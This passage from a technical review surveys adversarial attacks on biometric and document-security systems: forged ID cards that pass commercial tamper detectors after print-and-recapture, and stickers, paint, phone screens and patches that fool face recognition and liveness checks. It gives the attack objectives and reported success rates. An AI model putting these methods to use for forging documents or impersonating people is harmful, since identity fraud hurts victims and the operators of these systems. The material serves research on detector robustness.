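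Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built *ADCD-Net*, a detector that analyses these stored values together with the colour image. *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* (2026) also uses DCT and quantisation, so researchers are still working with compression traces.

Forgery also leaves traces in the lettering and the background. Qu and colleagues sort the signs of altered text into six groups: texture, fit with the surroundings, alignment, edges, font, and whether the words make sense. Someone who types over a date of birth may use a slightly wrong font weight, or leave a patch where the card's fine background pattern stops. ADCD-Net is based on the assumption that forgers mostly change text. It estimates from the background what untouched areas look like, then compares the whole page with that estimate.

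Generative AI removes some of these signs and introduces others. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of forged identity documents, reports 200 attempts to replace text on cards with generative models. The models rendered the characters correctly in 98% of the English fields, but only 12% of the Chinese and 6% of the Bengali ones. A detector could look for malformed characters, although these may become rarer as the models improve.

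The last kind of trace comes from recapture, which means photographing or scanning a printed or displayed copy. Printers produce shades of colour from tiny dots, a technique called halftoning. Scanning a printed card and printing the scan lays a second set of dots over the first, and the two can interfere to form wavy bands called moiré. A photograph of a screen can show similar bands, because the screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera's. Paper copies are harder to recognise. Zhao, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images*, point out that a genuine document and its copy are both flat printed surfaces, so a detector can't use depth to tell them apart, as it can with a face and a photograph of one.

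### Locating an edit and judging a whole card

Some detectors locate an edit by marking the pixels they classify as forged. Others classify the whole card as genuine or forged. Researchers usually rate the first kind by a pixel-level F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that are forged with the share of forged pixels that the detector marks. A perfect score is 1. A common measure for the second kind is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts forged cards at the same rate as it rejects genuine ones. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

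A marked region gives a clerk something to check, while a single score for the whole card doesn't. Judging the card as a whole also has a drawback familiar from malware images: the software shrinks the picture, and a small edit contributes little to what remains. Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, tested an alternative called FLiD. One network finds the photograph and the text fields, another turns each field into a list of numbers, and a small classifier scores each list. The card's score is that of its most suspicious field:

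P(card is genuine) = min(P(photograph is genuine), P(each text field is genuine))

An average would let five genuine fields outweigh one forged one, which the minimum prevents. The table gives the equal error rates.

| What the forger changed | Whole card | Single fields (FLiD) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 53.4% | 24.7% |
| Text | 47.5% | 18.5% |
| Both | 51.2% | 23.2% |

The improvement of 28 to 29 percentage points is large, but the two networks differed in their training as well as in the area they inspected. Kumar and colleagues trained the whole-card network from scratch on only 362 synthetic cards, whereas the network that describes FLiD's fields had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. Das and colleagues report that the developers of the whole-card design trained theirs on 190,000 images. Its chance-level results here are therefore probably due as much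 to the shortage of data as to the design. FLiD had a smaller lead, of 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy, over TruFor, a general image-forgery detector that came already trained.

FLiD also depends heavily on finding the fields precisely. When people outlined the text fields by hand, the equal error rate for altered text fell from 18.5% to 1%. With one rough box around all the text, it rose to 36%. An attacker might therefore try to make the first network miss a forged field. The formula takes the minimum over only the fields that this network finds, so a missed field wouldn't count unless the operator rejects cards with missing fields. Kumar and colleagues did not test such an attack.

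### Error rates without an adversary

Ordinary handling can destroy the evidence before anyone attacks the detector. Compression traces depend on the grid of 8 by 8 pixel blocks. If someone trims one column of pixels from a payslip and saves it again, each new block overlaps two old ones, and the gaps in the stored values that detectors look for fill up.

Wong and colleagues measured the effect on DTD, an earlier detector that combines DCT values with the colour image but doesn't check whether the grid is intact. Its F1 score on undistorted images was 0.935. Cropping 2% from the edges, shifting the picture by one pixel or shrinking it to 98% of its size cut the score by 68% to 73%, to between 0.25 and 0.30. For ADCD-Net, the same changes cut it by only 23% to 26%, to about 0.7. ADCD-Net combines its two sources of evidence as

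features = colour features + s × DCT features

where s, between 0 and 1, is the network's estimate that the grid is still aligned. Wong and colleagues taught it to make this estimate by showing it images whose alignment they had deliberately broken.

On cropped images, ADCD-Net scored 0.689 with its own estimate of s and 0.681 when the researchers set s to 0, so its resilience to cropping comes mostly from its ability to work without the compression evidence. The estimate helped more on files resaved as JPEGs with the grid intact, raising the score from 0.717 to 0.783. On 1,000 genuine document images, ADCD-Net had the lowest false-alarm rate of the four detectors compared, 1.2% versus 5.8% for DTD.

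Nobody chose these distortions for their effect on a particular detector, so a deliberate attacker should be able to degrade its performance at least as much. However, a detector with a low F1 score may still stop some forged documents, because it may send a forged page to a clerk even if it marks the wrong part.

Das and colleagues ran a harder test, using card designs that were not in the detectors' training data. They made 140 forged cards with generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, then added 136 images of genuine documents. They tested nine models, including detectors built for documents and general-purpose AI models that accept images. The equal error rate ranged from 13.8% for GPT-5 to 52.1% for a specialised recapture detector. At their default settings, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the forged images. When thresholds were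 set to accept only 1% of the forged images, every model rejected at least 73% of the genuine documents.

The sample is small, and the four photographs of each card aren't independent. The test took place in June 2026 but included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which date from 2025, so newer models might do better. Still, error rates like these limit how much an adversarial example could improve a forger's chances. If a detector accepts 30% of forged cards and its decisions on different cards are independent, someone who submits four forged cards has a 76% chance of getting at least one through. If the operator tightens the threshold, most genuine customers go to manual review, where a clerk makes the decision.

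The results also depend on the documents available for testing. Privacy law keeps most real identity documents out of public collections. Of the public datasets that Das and colleagues examined, only one contained material from real documents, and that material was limited to small patches from 30 people's Spanish cards. The others used mock-ups or synthetic designs. None combined printed copies, digital edits and entirely generated documents. Das and colleagues call the difference between such tests and actual use the "Reality Gap", and warn that a detector may learn the peculiarities of a mock-up instead of the signs of forgery.

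Public tests may understate what a commercial detector can do. In two competitions that the survey describes, models trained on companies' large private collections did much better than those trained on public data. Commercial detectors do still miss forgeries. Li and colleagues, whose work Das and colleagues summarise, grouped 20,448 Canadian identity documents by similarity and found 276 cases of physical fraud, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. This shows that detectors can overlook whole batches of similar fakes, but it doesn't mean that they miss 80% of all fraud, because the method looked specifically for new kinds.

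Careful editing can also hide changes from a detector without any attack on the model. The DeepID challenge of 2025, which Das and colleagues also cover, drew 26 teams and included a private set of 20,000 real documents. Some of the forgeries had small text edits finished with Poisson blending, which smooths the transition between a pasted area and its surroundings. No team could locate these edits, and their scores for agreement between marked and altered pixels were close to zero, the value expected from chance.

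### Perturbations computed against the detector

An adversarial example for a document detector would start from a finished forgery. Against a detector that locates edits, the attacker would look for a perturbation that lowers its suspicion across the altered area:

minimise Σ pᵢ(x + δ), over the edited pixels i, with δ in S

Here x is the forged image, δ is the perturbation and S the set of allowed changes, as before, and pᵢ is the detector's probability that pixel i is forged. A single probability replaces the sum when the attack targets a whole-card classifier. Both attacks differ from changing a page so that text-recognition software reads a value that people don't see.

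Document detectors present an attacker with some difficulties that ordinary image classifiers don't. A perturbation is itself an edit, and it might add the same faint irregularities in noise and texture that these detectors look for. Detectors that use stored DCT values depend on a rounding step, which gives no useful gradient, so the attacker would have to approximate it. Saving the file as a JPEG may also erase part of a fine perturbation. These difficulties don't rule out an attack, because the optimisation can account for the detector's response to the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack on photographs already allowed for one kind of rounding.

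Some of the detectors would also be easy for an attacker to study. Wong and colleagues have published ADCD-Net's code. FLiD trains only a small classifier, with 191,000 parameters, on top of a widely available network whose weights stay unchanged. Anyone who knew this design could build a close surrogate model, though no one has shown how well an attack on the surrogate would transfer to FLiD.

The most direct test was a 2020 contest in Alibaba's Security AI Challenger Program. *CTP-Net* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an adversarial attack competition on forged documents. Its dataset contains 3,005 forged images in nine categories, including contracts, business certificates and trademark licences. The images had been processed in unspecified ways to defeat forensic detection. Qu and colleagues describe the forgeries as made by hand. The processing may have included perturbations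 computed against a model, or only simpler steps such as blurring and compression.

Liao and colleagues later used the images to test detectors that locate edits. Two general image-forgery detectors, used as released, had F1 scores of only 0.07. Another, which they retrained for the task, scored 0.38, and their own scored 0.45. Theirs combines a network for the texture of characters with one for the texture of the whole image, which scored 0.20 and 0.35 when used separately. Small edits were the hardest to find, with the combined detector scoring 0.32 when less than a tenth of the image was forged and 0.62 when more than half was.

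The low scores show that the dataset is difficult, but they are not attack success rates. Liao and colleagues had no scores for the same forgeries without the processing, so it is unclear how much the processing helped the forgers. The two weakest detectors were also at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on documents. Liao and colleagues add that software labelled the forged areas, sometimes wrongly, which would make even a good detector look worse.

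Developers of forgery detectors have used adversarial inputs mainly for training. Wong and colleagues mention a general image-forgery detector trained with adversarial noise to help it handle compression by social networks. Das and colleagues describe a recapture detector trained alongside a network that kept generating new distortions for it to resist. Neither group reports any test of the finished detector against perturbations computed to fool it. The experiments on FLiD and ADCD-Net didn't include such attacks either, and the four classes of forgery in the 2026 survey don't cover them.

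That leaves the 2020 contest as the only direct test on edited documents, and it provides no success rate. Other tests may well exist, especially inside companies, since Kumar and colleagues note that most industrial datasets and working systems are proprietary. One contest isn't enough to estimate how often these attacks would succeed, and the shortage of tests isn't evidence that detectors resist them. The detectors are neural networks of the same general kind as those that white-box attacks have fooled in other tasks, so it is reasonable to expect that an attacker who has the model could fool them too. It is unknown how well attacks would work without the model, or after a page has been printed and photographed.

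### Forging a card and recapturing it

A forger can remove the traces of editing instead of computing a perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a system called ForgeNet. One network replaced the text on a scanned card while imitating its typeface and background. Another gave the new text the colour shifts and noise that printing and scanning had left on the rest of the card. A third removed the dots left by the original printing, which would have interfered with the dots from the next printing. The researchers then printed and rescanned the result, so that the old and new text went through the same final steps.

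The researchers started from a scan of one Chinese identity card and made ten forged versions, with the names, identity numbers and other details of members of their research group. They uploaded the recaptured images to commercial services from Baidu, Tencent and Megvii (Face++), three companies that claimed to detect both editing and recapture. All ten images passed the checks of all three services. Face++ put the probability of editing at zero for nine of the images and at 0.9% for the tenth. It put the probability that each was an ordinary photograph of an identity card at between 91% and 99.6%. The researchers state that the images passed Baidu's and Tencent's checks but give no scores.

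Ten successes out of ten would happen about 11% of the time even if the true success rate were only 80%. All ten images also came from the same card. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues did not report submitting the forged images before recapture. The services might have accepted those too, in which case the careful editing alone was enough. The experiment shows that the complete procedure worked against three commercial products in 2021, but not how much recapture contributed.

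ForgeNet's networks learned to make an edited card resemble a genuine scan, without computing a perturbation or using any detector's score or gradient. The same ten forgeries passed three services, and the only adjustment the researchers describe was changing the scans' resolution to suit the image size each service required. A perturbation computed on one model may fail on another, but a forgery that no longer contains the expected traces should pass any detector that relies on them. It would probably fool a person too. Training on perturbed images wouldn't restore the missing evidence, so the operator needs another source, such as signs of a second printing or the document's chip.

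Recapture removes one set of traces, but Das and colleagues note that a printed and photographed forgery picks up printer noise and the texture of its new surface, which a suitable detector can use. In one of the studies they summarise, Rocamora and colleagues adapted a detector to real identity cards from four Latin American countries, using cards from 50 people for each new country. Its average equal error rate on printed and on-screen copies was 3.1%. The nine models in the 2026 test did far worse on printed forgeries, but they had not been adapted to the cards used. The results suggest that recapture works best against a detector that has not been adapted to the document or the equipment used to copy it. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 that recapture detectors became much less accurate when the printers and cameras differed from those in their training data.

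### Handwritten signatures

Signature verification software checks who wrote a signature, which is a separate task from detecting edits to a page. It compares an image of the signature with specimens from the supposed signer and accepts it if the match is close enough. Tests on edited documents are scarce, but Hafemann and colleagues studied computed perturbations of signature images in 2019.

An attacker may want signature verification software to accept a forged signature or to reject a genuine one, for example to disown a contract. Rejection is probably easier, since any change that weakens the match helps. To get a forgery accepted, the attacker has to move its score towards a match with one particular person's handwriting. A skilled forgery starts close to the acceptance threshold, so it should need a smaller perturbation than a careless one.

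A plain background makes the perturbation harder to hide. Faint noise that would go unnoticed in a photograph of a crowd can show up on white paper, and software that cleans the page before comparing signatures may remove it. An attacker who has to sign on paper has even less freedom, because the perturbation must be made with a pen and still work after scanning.

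## Face matching: dodging and impersonation

Like signature verification, face recognition compares a new image with a stored one, but its attackers usually have to work through a camera. Anything meant to mislead the model must then be on or near the person's face when the camera takes the picture.

### How software compares two faces

First, a separate model called a face detector draws a box around each face in the picture. The software then crops the picture to that box and aligns the face. The simplest method turns and scales the face until the eyes are in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two-thirds of its errors.

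A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. In training, it learns to give photographs of one person embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, and photographs of different people embeddings that point in different directions. Most current systems compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

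The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of both lists gives a score from −1 to 1 that depends only on their directions. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

The system reports a match when the similarity exceeds its threshold. The examples below use a threshold of 0.4, but a real one depends on the model and on how many false matches the operator will accept.

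Verification compares a face with one stored reference, as when a phone checks whether its owner is holding it. Identification searches a whole list, and every extra name is another chance of a false match. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, searching a watch list of 10,000 people would raise a false alert for nearly one passer-by in ten. The operator of a long list therefore needs a higher match threshold than a phone maker using the same face-matching model. A higher threshold makes it easier to avoid recognition and harder to pass as another person.

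### Two objectives

Let f be the network that produces embeddings, x a photograph of the attacker and δ the change that a worn pattern makes to it. For dodging, the attacker minimises the similarity to a reference photograph of themselves:

minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(r_self))

For impersonation, the attacker maximises the similarity to a photograph of the chosen victim:

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(r_victim))

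As with signatures, forcing a match is harder than preventing one, even though the formulas look symmetrical. The impersonator has to move the embedding towards one particular point.

Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested dodging and impersonation with printed forehead stickers on the same ten people. Without a sticker, a wearer's average similarity was 0.92 to their own reference and 0.09 to their victim's. To cross a threshold of 0.4, the average dodger had to lose 0.52 and the average impersonator had to gain only 0.31. Yet the dodging stickers lowered the average to 0.31, well past the threshold, while the impersonation stickers raised it only to 0.30, still short of it. Measured as an angle, the average dodger's embedding moved from 23° to 72° away from their own reference, and the average impersonator's moved only from 85° to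 73° away from the victim's.

Identification can make impersonation easier. If a door opens for any of 500 employees, an intruder can impersonate the one whose embedding is already closest to their own. Zheng and colleagues assigned the victims at random, so their results don't reflect this advantage.

### What a pattern needs to survive the camera

Someone standing in front of a camera can't spread a faint perturbation over the whole picture, but they can cover a small area with a conspicuous pattern. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the resulting picture as

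x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where p is the pattern and M is a mask with the value 1 where the pattern covers the face and 0 elsewhere. The mask replaces the limit on the size of the perturbation. Inside it, pixels can take any colour the attacker is able to produce.

The usual way to allow for changes in pose, light and distance is expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern for many simulated conditions at once:

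minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(Tᵢ(x, p)), f(r)) + α · TV(p)

Each Tᵢ places the pattern on the face and then randomly changes the picture, for example by rotating it, shrinking it or altering its brightness. L measures how far the attack is from its goal, and the sum averages L over n such pictures. Zheng and colleagues also used photographs of each wearer with four expressions, because a smile or an open mouth also changes how the face looks on camera.

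Weighting all conditions equally can make the optimisation harder, since some are much more difficult than others. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave condition i a weight of 1 − Lᵢ/λ, where Lᵢ is its loss, and gradually raised λ. With λ at 0.6, a condition with a loss of 0.3 has a weight of 0.5, and one with a loss of 0.54 has a weight of 0.1. When λ reaches 1, the weights are 0.7 and 0.46, so the harder condition counts for much more. On simulated pictures of one wearer, this approach improved more slowly at first than equal weighting but ended with a better result.

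The total variation term, TV(p), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Total variation is very high for a black and white chequerboard with squares one pixel wide, and low for a gentle shift from grey to white. Fine detail tends to blur in the printer or the camera, so the penalty makes the optimisation favour patches of colour large enough to survive both.

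Colours also change, because a printer can't produce every colour a screen can show and the camera alters the printed colours again. Zheng and colleagues printed and photographed a palette of colours, then trained a small network to predict how each would come out, so that the optimisation could account for the change. For the three wearers they tested, this lowered the similarity from 0.29 to 0.22, from 0.38 to 0.32 and from 0.19 to 0.16. All three scores were below the 0.4 threshold even without the correction, so it didn't change the outcome.

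A wearer can't place a sticker exactly where planned, and paper bends around a forehead, so the simulation includes small shifts and some curvature. The general position still has to stay fixed, because the face recognition model relies on some parts of the face more than others. In *On adversarial patches*, Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) attacked ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, with patches for the nose, the forehead and glasses. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect of position in those experiments as dramatic.

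Shen and colleagues found that three models relied mostly on the areas around the eyes, nose and mouth. Their method produces three small stickers for such areas, shaped to leave the eyes and mouth uncovered. More stickers generally worked better, but a liveness check may reject a face covered with them because they amount to a mask.

### From spectacle frames to stickers

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced the printed spectacle frames in *Accessorize to a crime* (2016) and used them for both dodging and impersonation, mainly in white-box attacks. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the same group trained a neural network to generate the frames and reported that the new ones were more robust and less conspicuous.

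Zheng and colleagues point out that these experiments used fairly small systems, which recognised at most 143 people and gave each a score. Models such as ArcFace learn from millions of photographs of tens of thousands of people and compare embeddings. In *AdvHat* (2019), Komkov and Petiushko attacked ArcFace with a rectangular printed sticker on the front of a hat. Zheng and colleagues credit them with showing that the spectacle frames did not work against such a model. Komkov and Petiushko tested ten people but collected only 128 images, all for dodging.

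Zheng's group compared the hat method with their own on the same ten people, using ArcFace and giving the attacker full access to the model. Their stickers were 13 cm wide and 5.8 cm high. The last two columns of the table show how many wearers would have succeeded at a threshold of 0.4.

| Goal | No sticker | Hat method | Zheng's method | Hat method, successes | Zheng's method, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
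| Dodging | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Impersonation | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The paper's example of a successful dodge is a wearer whose similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.27. The system would no longer have recognised this person at a threshold of 0.4 but still would have at 0.25, which is why Zheng and colleagues report similarities instead of success rates. The most successful impersonator's similarity rose from 0.16 to 0.46, enough to pass at 0.4 but not at 0.5.

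The conditions were mild. Wearers sat still 50 cm from an iPhone 12, which moved along a rail, changing the angle by at most 5° to either side and 2° up or down. The comparison in the table used a neutral expression and normal room light.

The dodging results do not seem easy to repeat. The researchers photographed three of the wearers again for tests with other lighting and expressions. With the same method, a neutral face and normal light, the similarity scores rose from 0.25, 0.31 and 0.28 to 0.50, 0.44 and 0.50. At a threshold of 0.4, all three wearers would have avoided a match in the first set of photographs, and none in the second. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which might be due to a fresh print or a slightly different position on the forehead.

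Expression also mattered. One of these wearers reached 0.65 with an open mouth when the sticker was optimised for a neutral face at one light level. A sticker optimised for several expressions and light levels lowered this to 0.54, still well above 0.4.

The impersonation stickers transferred only partly to other models. On three models other than ArcFace, the average similarity to the victim rose by 0.08 to 0.12, about half the rise on ArcFace. Zheng and colleagues call the performance of current attacks "far from satisfactory", even though they made no attempt to keep the stickers inconspicuous.

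Shen and colleagues were more optimistic, reporting that their shaped stickers improved the success rate of physical attacks by about 50% over the generated spectacle frames, for both dodging and impersonation, on ArcFace, FaceNet and CosFace. They too assumed full knowledge of the model, but suggest that an attacker without it could train a substitute.

### A forehead patch built from queries

More recent attacks don't require the model's weights. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used only ArcFace's similarity scores to design a grey forehead patch for dodging. Their search starts with a blank rectangle and tries 32 random soft-edged blobs in each round. It keeps the blob that lowers the similarity most, and occasionally restarts from a blank patch to avoid getting stuck. The same patch is meant to work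 for any wearer.

According to the paper's summary, the attack takes about 10,000 queries, but the paper's example of a full search uses about 20,000. At 20 requests a minute, the limit of one free plan, sending 10,000 queries to a commercial face-matching service would take more than eight hours. An attacker can avoid the limit by querying a surrogate model on their own computer and relying on the resulting image to transfer to the service.

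To measure transfer, Kaznacheev and colleagues digitally added the patch to photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection, and tested the patch on models not used in the search. They also tried two simpler coverings. The figures are dodging success rates, the share of pairs of photographs whose similarity fell below the model's threshold.

| What covers the forehead | ArcFace (queried) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
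|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle without an optimised pattern | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Optimisation produced almost all of the effect on ArcFace, but on FaceNet, covering the forehead with an unoptimised image of someone else's forehead produced most of the effect. The high transfer rate is therefore partly due to FaceNet's weakness when something unfamiliar covers the forehead, and only partly due to a pattern that carries over from one model to another.

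Restricting the patch to shades of grey increased its success rate on ArcFace from 70.1% to 80.7%. This is surprising, because every grey patch is also a possible colour patch, so a perfect search would do at least as well with colour. The restriction probably helps by leaving fewer possibilities to search. It also avoids much of the trouble with printed colours.

For the physical test, ten people each wore the patch in two 60-second videos, one in indoor light and one in daylight. They walked towards the camera while moving their heads by up to 15°. The paper doesn't name the camera model. Software compared the face in each frame with a large collection of faces that included ten reference photographs of every participant. ArcFace misidentified between 63% and 72% of the frames, depending on the light and the collection, and FaceNet misidentified between 92% and 99%.

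Kaznacheev and colleagues don't report how often the models misidentified the same people without a patch. This omission matters most for FaceNet, which performed badly even with simple coverings. The results are also for single frames, whereas a watch-list camera captures many. If ArcFace still identifies the wearer correctly in about a third of frames, a system that raises an alert after one confident match would probably recognise them within seconds. A system that requires agreement over many frames would be easier to evade. The researchers note that a human observer would probably spot the patch.

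### Patterns on a phone screen

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the printed pattern with one on a smartphone, which the attacker holds near the mouth. The attacker no longer needs a printer and can change the pattern immediately. Software computes each pattern from a photograph of the attacker, targeting ArcFace, CosFace and a third model, MagFace, together in the hope that a pattern that fools all three will also fool an unknown system.

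The target was one commercial face recognition camera, which the researchers could not inspect. For each method compared, five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for a total of 125 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the camera identified the volunteer as someone else.

The new method succeeded in 48% of attempts, and a version with a smoothness penalty succeeded in 56%. Three earlier methods, also shown on the phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%. The camera still detected a face with reasonably high confidence, so the attack didn't work simply by hiding the face from the detector.

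The smoothed patterns did better than the unsmoothed ones on the camera and on both of the other systems that Leonenkova and colleagues tried. They had expected smoothness to matter less on a screen than on paper, and presented removing it as an advantage. The difference on the camera was only ten attempts out of 125, which could be chance with five people, but the results don't support the idea that screens make smoothing unnecessary.

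The paper states that the camera still detects the person correctly when the phone shows a blank screen or a random pattern, but it gives no success rates for either. Those rates would show how many of the failures came from the pattern and how many from the phone covering part of the face. The 24% for the weakest earlier method is a rough guide, since those patterns covered the face in the same way.

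The practical value of dodging depends on the setting. The researchers describe a door that fails to recognise an authorised user, which only keeps that user out. Dodging is useful against a watch list, but a person walking past with a bright pattern held to their mouth may attract attention.

### Painted faces

Paint follows the shape of the face and needs no special equipment. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed stripes and chevrons that people can paint on in five to ten minutes to protect against surveillance. They optimised only the width, angle and colours of the bands. A pattern with so few settings can't exploit a model as precisely as one with thousands of free pixels, but small mistakes in copying it do less harm. For most models, slight changes to a pattern altered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

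The researchers tested the patterns first on existing photographs to which GPT-5.2 had added the paint, and then on people. Twenty participants posed in five positions at two distances, unpainted and with three different patterns, and those who normally wore glasses posed both with and without them. This produced 1,120 high-quality photographs in consistent light. The researchers then used ten face recognition models to check whether photographs showed the same person.

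The models averaged 99.5% accuracy on unpainted faces. The best pattern reduced this to 80.2% on real faces, compared with 26.2% in the generated images. One large model, IResNet100, was 11.7% accurate on the generated images but 95.0% accurate on the real faces. The two sets showed different people in different conditions, so the comparison isn't exact, but anyone relying on the simulation would have greatly overestimated the protection. The simulation was more useful for ranking patterns, since the pattern that did best there also did best on people.

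A random pattern lowered the average accuracy to 94.9%, so about a quarter of the best pattern's effect came from wearing any paint at all. The choice of model mattered more. With the best pattern, the two versions of FaceNet were right 49% and 55% of the time, while all three models based on transformers, a newer type of network, stayed above 90%.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint usually lowered the similarity between two photographs of a person, but often not enough to fall below the match threshold. With a stricter threshold, more of these drops would prevent a match. That may be why several participants said they couldn't unlock their phones while painted, although nobody measured how often this happened. The researchers also expect the paint to work better against searches of very long lists, but concede that covering the face would hide a person more reliably.

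### How the face detector can spoil an attack

All these attacks assume something about how the system prepares a picture before computing its embedding. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three dodging attacks, the kind people might use to protect pictures they post online. The attacker always had the correct recognition model, ArcFace, and prepared the pictures with one of seven face detectors, but the system under attack might use a different one.

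When both sides used the same detector, at least 99% of the altered photographs escaped recognition. The table shows dodging success rates for one of the attacks, LowKey, with some of the other detector combinations.

| Attacker's detector | System uses MTCNN | System uses Dlib | System uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 80% | 22% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 97% | 100% |

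The worst case was a fall of 78 percentage points to 22%, when the attacker prepared the pictures with CenterFace and the system used OpenCV's detector. Each detector draws a different box around the face, so the recognition model receives a different crop. A perturbation tuned to one crop then reaches the model at another scale and position, and the model may also rely on different parts of the face.

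The size of the mismatch doesn't fully explain the losses. For attacks made with CenterFace, the overlap between the two boxes accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Attacks made with OpenCV's detector also worked well on systems with other detectors, but attacks made with other detectors generally didn't work well on systems with OpenCV's. The threshold may be part of the reason, because Croft and colleagues set it separately for each detector, at the point where the system accepted 5% of strangers. They don't report how often each system failed to recognise unaltered photographs, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary errors.

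Even an attacker who knows the detector can lose part of the perturbation's effect, because the perturbation slightly shifts the box that the detector draws around the face. When the researchers ran MTCNN again on pictures altered with LowKey, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 94%. That shift raised the average similarity to the original photograph from −0.58 to −0.30.

Resizing had much less influence. Croft and colleagues compared four common methods of shrinking a picture, and changing the system's method barely affected two of the three attacks. The third, the momentum iterative method, failed when the attacker used nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. The similarity stayed between 0.87 and 0.99, compared with about −0.1 when the attacker used any other method. This is probably because the attack altered only the pixels that nearest-neighbour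 resizing keeps, and the other methods averaged those few changes away. The other two attacks include blurring or rotation, which would spread the changes over more pixels.

An attacker who does not know which detector a system uses can average over several, as with unknown camera angles. When Croft and colleagues optimised LowKey for a mixture of crops and resizing methods, its success against the system with OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90%. The gain could be smaller against an unfamiliar detector, because the mixture came from the same software library as the detectors in the test.

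The study tested only altered image files in which the faces were already aligned. A printed patch optimised for many positions and sizes might tolerate a different crop better than these perturbations did, but its wearer can't check which crop the system uses. The camera in Leonenkova's test applied its own undisclosed preparation steps, so the test's success rates of 48% and 56% already include any loss from those steps.

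## Access systems with a liveness check

A face matcher measures only how alike two faces are. If a door relied on the matcher alone, an intruder could open it with a good photograph from the victim's online profile. Access systems therefore add a liveness check, so the attacker's picture has to pass both tests.

### Two tests for one picture

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe a chain of three models. A liveness model decides whether the face is real, a quality model rejects poor pictures, and a matcher compares the face with the stored reference. One rejection ends the attempt. Leaving the quality model aside,

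P(success) = P(passes liveness) × P(matches, given that it passes liveness)

Separate success rates against the matcher and the liveness check don't show how often an attack defeats both. Suppose adversarial patterns fool the matcher in 50% of attempts and pass the liveness check in 40%. If the two outcomes are independent, 20% of attempts succeed. If the liveness check rejects the patterns strong enough to fool the matcher, the success rate may be zero.

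Whether the liveness check or the face match is harder to pass depends on the attacker's method. Someone wearing stickers has the advantage of a real face in the liveness check, but may lose it if the stickers cover too much of the face. A printed photograph of the victim already matches, but any change that hides the signs of printing may damage the features used for matching.

An attacker can include both tests in one optimisation:

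minimise L_match(x + δ) + λ · L_live(x + δ)

Each L measures how far the picture is from passing one test, and λ sets the balance between them. When the two gradients oppose each other, a step that helps with one test hurts the other. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack by Zhou and colleagues that balances deceiving the matcher against evading the liveness check in this way.

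Cao's group adapted four existing black-box attacks, each in two versions, and tested them on 200 image files of printed or on-screen faces. They allowed changes as large as those in their own method. Five of the eight versions got every picture past the liveness model, but these five succeeded against the whole chain only 1% to 47% of the time, because the changes had disfigured the faces so badly that the later stages rejected many of them.

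Their own method had the same problem at first. In a trial on 50 pictures, a search that ignored picture quality beat the liveness model every time but had an overall success rate of only 29%. Giving quality some weight in the search raised the overall rate to 94%, and the search still beat the liveness model every time. The conflict is real, but an attacker who plans for it can sometimes avoid most of it.

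### What liveness checks measure

Many liveness checks look for the texture and fine noise of paper and screens. Others wait for a blink or prompt the user to turn their head. Depth is another clue, since a photograph is flat. Some devices measure depth with a special sensor, while others estimate it from an ordinary picture. Cao and colleagues attacked CDCN++, a model that uses the second method and is based on a network trained to find no facial depth in fakes.

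The international standard for testing these checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, use three of its error measures:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the check accepts as real.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real faces that it rejects as fakes.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attempts that the system accepts as a match.

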